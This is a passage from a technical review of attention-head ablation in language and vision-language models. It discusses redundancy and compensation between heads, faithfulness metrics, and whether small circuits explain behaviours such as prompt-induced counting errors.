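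| | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Without A, with B held at its original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redundancy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Active compensation | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With separate contributions, heads A and B each add 2. With redundancy, both heads copy the word "dog" to a position where an MLP adds 4 if it receives at least one copy. With active compensation, A normally adds 4 and B adds nothing, but B adds 3.5 when A is missing.

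Under both redundancy and compensation, removing either head alone lowers the score by at most 0.5, so each head looks unimportant even though removing both lowers the score by 4. Under compensation, the small drop after removing A is the net result of two large changes, a loss of 4 from A and a gain of 3.5 from B. Removing A while holding B at its original output distinguishes the two cases, because the score stays at 4 under redundancy and falls to 0 under compensation.

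Redundancy can also occur within one head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example in which a head puts half its attention on each of two tokens that carry the same value, 1. If a researcher blocks one token, the softmax moves all the attention to the other, and the head still outputs 1. The same could happen when several image patches show the same object.

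Testing every pair of heads would reveal more of these relationships, but a model with 1,024 heads has more than 520,000 pairs. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead remove a known set of important heads and look for others whose removal then matters more:

growth = (effect of removing the candidate after the known set) − (effect of removing it alone)

One test of this compensation used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main heads that help supply the name and eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads changed the score gap between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

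The growth measure ranked a known backup above one other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that caused similar disruption at similar depths, the growth measure's rate fell to 40%, so general disruption doesn't explain the 94% result.

Growth alone can't distinguish redundancy from compensation, because B would grow in both examples, by 4 with redundancy and 3.5 with compensation. Gong and colleagues therefore also held the heads they had found at their original outputs after removing the main three. The gap between the names shrank sharply, as expected if the held heads had been actively compensating.

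### Removing random groups of heads

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with heads that carry image information to text. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They blocked one head's access to the photograph by replacing the keys and values of its image tokens with averages from 100 other images, but the head could still copy from text.

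Blocking one head at a time had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score in 80% of cases. The researchers then blocked a random 75% of heads, recorded the score, and repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph. They set the score to 1 with all heads intact and 0 with all heads blocked, and fitted a linear model:

predicted score = b + Σₙ θₙxₙ

Here xₙ is 1 if head n is intact and 0 if it is blocked, θₙ is the head's estimated contribution, and b is a constant.

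Blocking most of the heads helps because it often removes a head's substitutes. In the redundancy example above, the score is 4 whenever A is intact. When A is blocked, B is intact only 25% of the time, so the average score is 1. The method therefore estimates A's contribution as 3, whereas removing A alone gives 0. If the method blocked only 12.5% of heads, the estimate would be 0.5. Kim and colleagues also found that they could identify important heads more efficiently when they blocked more than half of the heads.

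The linear model explained between 77% and 92% of the variation in scores for combinations of heads that the researchers had not used to fit it. The most important heads were generally in the middle and later layers. Their contributions stayed similar when the researchers reworded the question or used sketches and clip art.

Kim and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against separate contributions. They counted how many heads were enough to keep the score above 0.8 with all others blocked, and how many they had to block to bring it below 0.2. The second number was much larger, especially in bigger models. If contributions simply added up, the two numbers would be the same, because blocking heads that supply 0.8 of the score would leave 0.2. The remaining heads must therefore supply more than their separate shares.

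Kim and colleagues interpret this as redundancy and mention self-repair as a reason single-head tests may fail. Their experiment can't distinguish redundancy from self-repair because it doesn't measure whether later heads change their outputs. One could test for self-repair by blocking the most important heads while holding the others at their original outputs.

Kim and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its attention to the image. Early heads in the LLaVA models often attended strongly to the image but contributed little. When prompt-copying heads were removed from LLaVA-OneVision, the largest attention shift was in layer 2, and these findings are a reason to interpret that shift cautiously. However, they didn't study that model or task.

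When Kim and colleagues kept only the heads needed for a score of 0.8, almost all the useful image information went directly to the tokens that introduce the reply. This direct route is therefore sufficient for most of the score, but the intact model may use other routes too. The heads they had already blocked may have carried the same information through the question tokens, which would reconcile their result with Zhang and colleagues' finding that image information reaches LLaVA's answers through those tokens.

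### Why a group can change answers that no single head can

In the blue-strawberry experiment by Lietzow and colleagues, removing the whole group of general-knowledge heads usually made the model switch its answer to the colour in the picture. The table compares this with the single head whose removal switched the most answers.

| Model | Heads in the group | Answers switched by removing the group | Answers switched by removing the most influential head |
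|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 85.5% of the answers that the group of heads switched could not be switched by any single head. In PaliGemma-3B, the figure was only 35.3%, because one head in layer 15 accounted for much of the effect. The paper attributes these differences to architecture, but size may also matter. In both model families tested at two sizes, the most influential head switched far fewer answers in the larger model. Kim and colleagues also found more redundancy in larger models, although they studied a different task.

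Lietzow and colleagues describe an answer as compensated when no single head could switch it, but heads that contribute separately could produce the same result. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 3 points and each of 21 heads adds 0.2 to that lead, without duplicating another head's contribution or changing its output when others are removed. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.8, so the answer stays the same. Removing all 21 takes away 4.2, and "blue" wins by 1.2.

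The scores are more informative than the number of switched answers, because removing single heads reduced the lead of the general-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points even when the answer stayed the same. If removing the whole group reduced the lead by more than the sum of these reductions, that would suggest redundancy or compensation, whereas separate contributions would be enough to explain a reduction equal to the sum.

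Removing a group of heads can also have a much smaller effect than the individual results suggest. For example, removing five prompt-copying heads from Qwen2-VL helped, but removing ten eliminated nearly all of that benefit.

### Compensation between image and text tokens

No published study appears to have measured active compensation across image and text tokens. Such a study would need to show that removing a head that reads one kind of token causes other components to change their outputs in a way that restores the original answer.

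The shift in attention after prompt-copying heads are removed doesn't qualify as compensation. Later layers did respond, but the models moved away from their original answers. If those layers had compensated for the missing heads, the models would have kept repeating the prompt's number.

Qwen3-VL-4B could still name objects after losing direct access to the image, but this is better evidence of redundancy than of compensation, because its question tokens already held the information. A model could also keep its accuracy by guessing common objects correctly, even if no other head has replaced the missing image information. *Process then Retrieve* reports that PaliGemma-3B's captions relied heavily on general language patterns after 50 vision heads were removed.

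The closest direct measurement comes from a model that processes only images. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed whole blocks of the network singly, in pairs and in groups, and compared the effects with those of disturbances of the same size. Compensation depended on what the removed block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. This makes compensation for lost visual information plausible but doesn't show whether text tokens can contribute to that compensation.

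The same methods could test this in a vision-language model. Researchers could block the heads that bring image information directly to the final position, then measure whether heads that read the question tokens contribute more to the correct answer. They could then repeat the test with the question-reading heads held at their original outputs. If the correct answer's score fell further, those heads had compensated by changing their outputs. If it stayed the same, they had either supplied the information already or made no difference, and blocking them as well would show which.

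## Can a small set of heads explain a behaviour if its effects spread?

Removing a few heads can correct a model's answer, shift attention in untouched layers and cause other components to compensate. Whether the heads still explain the behaviour depends on what counts as an explanation. On one view, a small set of heads explains a behaviour if the model needs them for that behaviour and little else. On another, the heads are only a place to intervene on the behaviour, and the explanation must include the later components that turn their output into an answer. A more sceptical view holds that several circuits can account for the same behaviour, so no single one is the explanation.

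### Four tests of a circuit claim

These views differ mainly over which tests a claim has to pass.

| Test | Question | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does the behaviour disappear without the heads? | Remove them, and compare with removing matched random heads |
| Sufficiency | Can the heads produce the behaviour? | Patch their outputs into a run that lacks the behaviour, or remove everything else |
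| Specificity | Do other abilities survive? | Remove the heads and test the model on other tasks |
| Mediation | Does the effect pass through the later components that the explanation names? | Change the heads while holding those components at their original outputs |

A set of heads can pass one test of sufficiency and fail another. In the first test, researchers patch the circuit's normal outputs into a corrupted run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the restored signal can then travel through components outside the circuit, so the heads can pass while relying on much of the network. The second test removes everything outside the circuit, which blocks those routes, and the same heads can then fail.

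Researchers score the stricter experiment as faithfulness, using the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with everything ablated) / (gap in the full model − gap with everything ablated)

If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.2 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 80%.

### The case for stopping at the heads

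Suppose a model describes four waterlilies when there are three, but gets the number right once researchers remove ten heads. Those heads made the difference, so they explain the error even though removing them also changed attention in later layers. Early heads act mostly through later layers, so such changes are expected. If an explanation had to include everything the heads affect, it would often include most of the network and be little help to someone trying to fix the error.

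On this view, good controls matter more than tracing how the effects spread. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* compared the prompt-copying heads with equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. Removing the prompt-copying heads lowered prompt-following by 41 to 54 percentage points, while removing random heads lowered it by 2 to 6. On the plain counting question, removing ten prompt-copying heads raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.2%, while removing ten random heads raised it only to 77.3%, so the larger gain depends on which heads are removed.

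The same study's CalTech101 test measured whether the models could still copy text when asked to. They had to repeat a sentence from the prompt if the image contained a certain object. With the heads removed, accuracy stayed at 100% in LLaVA-OneVision and 99% in Janus-Pro, and fell from 100% to 96% in Qwen2-VL. The models could still repeat a short sentence on request, although removing the heads made two of them less likely to repeat a correct count.

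Lietzow and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they removed the heads that promote general knowledge. This switched most answers about an object's usual colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of answers about its colour in the same picture. If the removal had just damaged the model's ability to name colours, it should have disrupted both kinds of answer.

However, an ability can survive an intervention on heads that normally contribute to it. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) blocked attention to the image in heads that are involved when a picture conflicts with general knowledge. Accuracy on POPE, a benchmark for object presence, did not change, whereas removing the image reduced both tested models to guessing. The researchers conclude that the heads are a dedicated mechanism for resolving conflicts. But other heads may have supplied the same image information, so the result shows only that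 the models can answer POPE without these heads' access to the image.

Showing that a behaviour depends on one part of a model explains very little if many other behaviours depend on it too. Wang, who mapped connections only in text models, deleted two of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. This removed 92.3% of the model's ability to predict a repeated sequence of random tokens, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. But the loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.6, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell to about a fifth of its previous value. The model evidently needed those directions for much more than copying.

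Even a clean result may explain only part of a behaviour. Lietzow and colleagues analysed cases where the intact model answered both colour questions correctly. When the picture conflicted with general knowledge, the models gave the usual colour only 18–56% of the time. The heads the study identified help explain why a general-knowledge answer appears when it does, but not why it so often fails to appear.

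### The case for including later components

Different mechanisms can produce the same ablation result. The prompt-copying heads might themselves determine whether the model answers "three" or "four", or they might pass the prompt's number to later heads that determine the answer. They might instead supply a general signal that later copying heads need. Removing them would correct the count in all three cases, so the correction doesn't show where the model makes the error.

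A text-only study shows that an intervention can work far from where information is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name, such as "Paris", and patched in the original MLP outputs from five layers at a time. They took those layers to hold more information about the fact the more the patch restored the probability of the correct answer.

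They then used ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer instead. In most layers, editing success had almost no correlation with how much information the first procedure had found there. In layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). This suggests that the first procedure did not show where to intervene. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the information measure raised this to 94.8%.

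Editing achieved, on average, at least 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability in every layer tested except the last. A successful edit was therefore very weak evidence that the fact had been stored in the edited layer.

Part of the mismatch arises because one procedure restores a true answer when the input is damaged, while the other forces a false answer when the input is normal. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble the first procedure, the two results were related, but the choice of layer still predicted editing success far better than the restoration results did. The study edited MLP weights and removed no heads, but its warning also applies to head removal, where the inference is again that if an intervention at some point changes the answer, the model must produce the answer there.

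Wang's results show that a short list of heads can omit many related ones. Five heads in GPT-2 small were already known to support in-context copying, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Wang used only the model's weights to group its 144 heads into communities by how strongly they could communicate. One community of 30 heads contained all five.

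| Heads frozen at their average output | Copying ability lost |
|---|---|
| Five known copying heads | 60.8% |
| Whole community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
| Random heads, matched in number and layer | 1.9% (median of five sets) |

The other 25 heads did little when ablated one at a time. Every community spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so a list of heads from only one part of the network would have missed much of this community. But the experiment doesn't show that the five known heads work through the other 25. Some of the 25 may do the same job in parallel, and Wang describes them as redundant.

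Lietzow and colleagues partly explain how the general-knowledge heads work. In their account, routing heads control which information moves forward, and later writing heads raise the score of the answer word. To identify writing heads, they took the difference between a head's outputs on the two colour questions, converted it into word scores, and checked whether either colour was among the 20 words whose scores rose or fell most. This test suggests what each head contributes, but showing that routing heads act through writing heads would also require holding the writing heads fixed while changing the routing heads.

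Knowing more of the pathway can lead to better interventions. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how three vision-language models handle questions about images and the same questions about text. They found that image tokens become similar to the matching text tokens only in later layers, after much of their information has passed to other tokens. They therefore ran each model once, copied the later image vectors into earlier layers, and ran it again. Accuracy on the image questions rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap with text. They chose the best-performing pair of layers for each case, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Doing the same with text vectors usually helped less.

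This view makes it hard to decide which components the explanation should leave out. Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit that scored above 80% for faithfulness. On average, it contained 7% of the model's components for text tasks and 15% for image tasks, counting each head or MLP neuron separately at each token position. An explanation can therefore include later components without including the whole network, as long as the faithfulness score is reliable.

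### How the ablation changes the circuit

Miller and colleagues tested that reliability on text models, mainly with GPT-2's circuit for choosing the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. The paper that introduced the circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's gap between the two names. With other reasonable methods, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

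The circuit's score depended on how the ablation was done. Replacing the outputs of excluded components with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at all token positions also gave lower scores than ablating only at those specified in the circuit's description. The circuit was originally described as a set of connections but tested by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which fits the description better, the median score was well above 100%.

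The result even depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 2 and 1. Dividing the average gaps gives 67%, while averaging the two percentages (50% and 200%) gives 125%. The real scores also varied greatly between prompts, so a circuit that matched the model on average failed to match it on many individual prompts.

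In a tiny model built to run a known program, the choice of ablation method determined whether one connection counted as part of the circuit. The connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Swapping in values from another input left that information intact, so the connection seemed unnecessary. Setting it to zero destroyed the information and stopped the program from working. Both results are correct, because swapping tests whether the connection carries information that differs between inputs, while zeroing tests whether the program needs the connection to run.

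The same issue applies to the prompt-copying heads. Mean ablation over an input's tokens ranks them by the part of their output that varies from token to token, and zeroing might have produced a different top ten. Miller and colleagues also note that ablating a whole component exposes everything downstream to the change, which may cause side effects. Cutting a head's connections to later components one at a time would show which ones the error depends on.

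### The case for several circuits

The ablation experiments already showed redundancy between individual heads. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make a stronger claim about whole circuits. In their main experiments, which also use GPT-2 and the name task, they searched for a sparse set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

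| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with only this circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with everything except this circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 of the 7,382 connections found appeared in every circuit. Searches without a penalty also produced circuits with little in common when the random starting values changed.

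The researchers argue that this follows from the residual stream, where the model's preference for an answer is roughly a sum of many small contributions. Different subsets of these contributions can have nearly the same total. If the right name needs a lead of 3, either 2 and 1.5 or 2.5 and 1 would be enough. The number of possible subsets grows very quickly with the size of the model.

They distinguish this from backup heads, which become active after an ablation, and say that the alternative circuits are already active normally. The table gives a reason to doubt that each circuit can do the task independently within the full model. Circuit B works when the rest of the network is switched off, but removing circuit A reduces accuracy to chance, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections remain, along with about 30,000 others. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the remaining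 connections interfere with circuit B.

The 20 circuits overlap little, but the 11 connections common to all of them scored over 90% on their own, and three of those connections scored 86.7%. Removing the three from the circuits already found lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%. Searches without the three succeeded when the researchers split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. A circuit therefore seems to need these three connections only if it has to handle both kinds of sentence.

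Circuits also look less unique when they have to reproduce less of the model's output. With another search method, the overlap between circuits was as low as 6% when they only had to choose the right name, but no lower than 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues still regard each circuit as meaningful, but as one of many ways to account for the task.

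In vision-language models, Nikankin and colleagues found that the circuits for image and text versions of five tasks, including counting and arithmetic, shared only 18% of their components on average. That alone doesn't show that one behaviour has two circuits, since the inputs differ. Their experiment swapping parts between the circuits comes closer to showing this. They divided each circuit into the parts that process the image or text data, the question, and the final position where the answer appears. Swapping either the question or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the level of random components.

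Different components can thus serve the same function in processing the question, even within one model and for one image task. The components that process the data are not interchangeable in this way, so a circuit found with text can't simply replace the part of the model that processes the image.

### Three sets of heads on the four tests

| Test | Prompt-copying heads | Visual heads found from question tokens | Heads that promote general knowledge |
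|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Passed | Passed, most clearly for sets found from object questions | Passed |
| Sufficiency | Not run | Not run; failed a related steering test at the usual strength | Passed in part: single heads shift the answer when patched |
| Specificity | Passed on three benchmarks | Passed in part: controls rule out general damage | Passed in part: colour questions about the same pictures |
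| Mediation | Not run | Not run | Not run |

A set of heads can pass a test of necessity without having a natural boundary. Kadir and Sonntag blocked different numbers of visual heads from the image. For the set identified using object questions about photographs, the effect was 0.015 with 20 heads, 0.126 with 100 and 0.145 with 160. The model depends on these heads more than on random ones, but the choice of 100 is a convention.

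The steering result doesn't truly test sufficiency, because forcing a head to attend to one place can make it produce an output it never normally would. Kadir and Sonntag list activation patching as future work. The specificity result should also be read narrowly. On eight benchmarks unrelated to the images used to find the heads, blocking these heads again had a much larger effect than blocking random ones. They appear to serve many visual tasks, so they can't explain what is peculiar to any one task.

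Passing the sufficiency test is not independent evidence for the general-knowledge heads, because Lietzow and colleagues selected them for moving the answer strongly in both directions when patched between the two colour questions. They didn't test whether the group could produce a general-knowledge answer with the rest of the network ablated. Their necessity test also has no matched random heads for comparison, although the small effect on questions about the picture partly makes up for this.

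### Which claims survive

The claim that these heads are needed for the error can be true however far the effects of ablating them spread to later layers, because an ablation measures the total effect, including how later components respond. The result could still be misleading if the replacement value damaged later layers and that damage removed the error. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the prompt-copying heads, because damage would rarely turn a false count into the true one, and true counts rose to 71–78%. The claim holds for the models, prompts and replacement values tested.

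Effects on other tasks can undermine the claim that certain heads are needed only for one error. The prompt-copying heads, for example, are not needed only for counting errors, since removing them also corrected colours and changed how the models wrote numbers. A broader description, such as copying details from the prompt, fits the results better.

The claim that these heads cause the error by drawing attention away from the image depends on how their effects spread, so it requires a mediation test. The rise in image attention after removing the heads could be a by-product.

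Ablation alone does not show that these heads compute the error, and for many of the prompt-copying heads such a claim is implausible. Seven of LLaVA-OneVision's ten are in layer 0, where they receive token vectors that no earlier layer of the language model has processed, and the model has 27 more layers in which to compare the prompt's number with the image. A direct test would patch the heads' outputs from a run with a false prompt into a run with a true one, while holding all later components at their original outputs. If the score for the false number still rose, the heads would be affecting the answer directly. If it rose only when later components could respond, part of the computation would happen in those components.

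To claim that a set of heads is the only circuit for the error, researchers would need to search for alternatives, and nobody has reported doing so for any of the three sets. They could repeat the original search with those heads excluded. If they found a second set that worked as well, they could still call the original heads a circuit for the error, but not the only one.
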